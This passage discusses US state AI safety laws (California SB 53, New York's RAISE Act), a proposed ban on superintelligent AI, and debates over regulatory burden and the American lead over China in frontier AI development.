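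California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic wrote its frontier compliance framework for this law, separately from its scaling policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for actual use.

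New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so state fines alone give a large developer little reason to delay a model. The duty to disclose may matter more, because a company that publishes a framework and then ignores it gives customers and investors evidence they can use. Illinois has also passed a law, which adds to the developers' case for a single national standard.

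Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone much further by proposing a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In the two-firm example, an effective ban would remove the option to proceed.

The objection that safety rules favour large firms applies to these laws too. The American Conservative argues that only wealthy, established companies could meet the requirements Amodei wants. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly called for lighter duties on small companies that aren't at the frontier. California's main duties also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

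David Sacks told critics that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and would create long queues of models awaiting approval. He also warned that China wouldn't adopt the same limits (Fortune, 2026). A law that binds every American developer removes the risk of losing to an American rival, but not to a Chinese one.

Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months. A rule that delayed every American developer once by six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If the rule added another six weeks with each new model and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would disappear after four to nine models. Amodei wants to slow China by other means and supports three bills for that purpose, including one on chip security.
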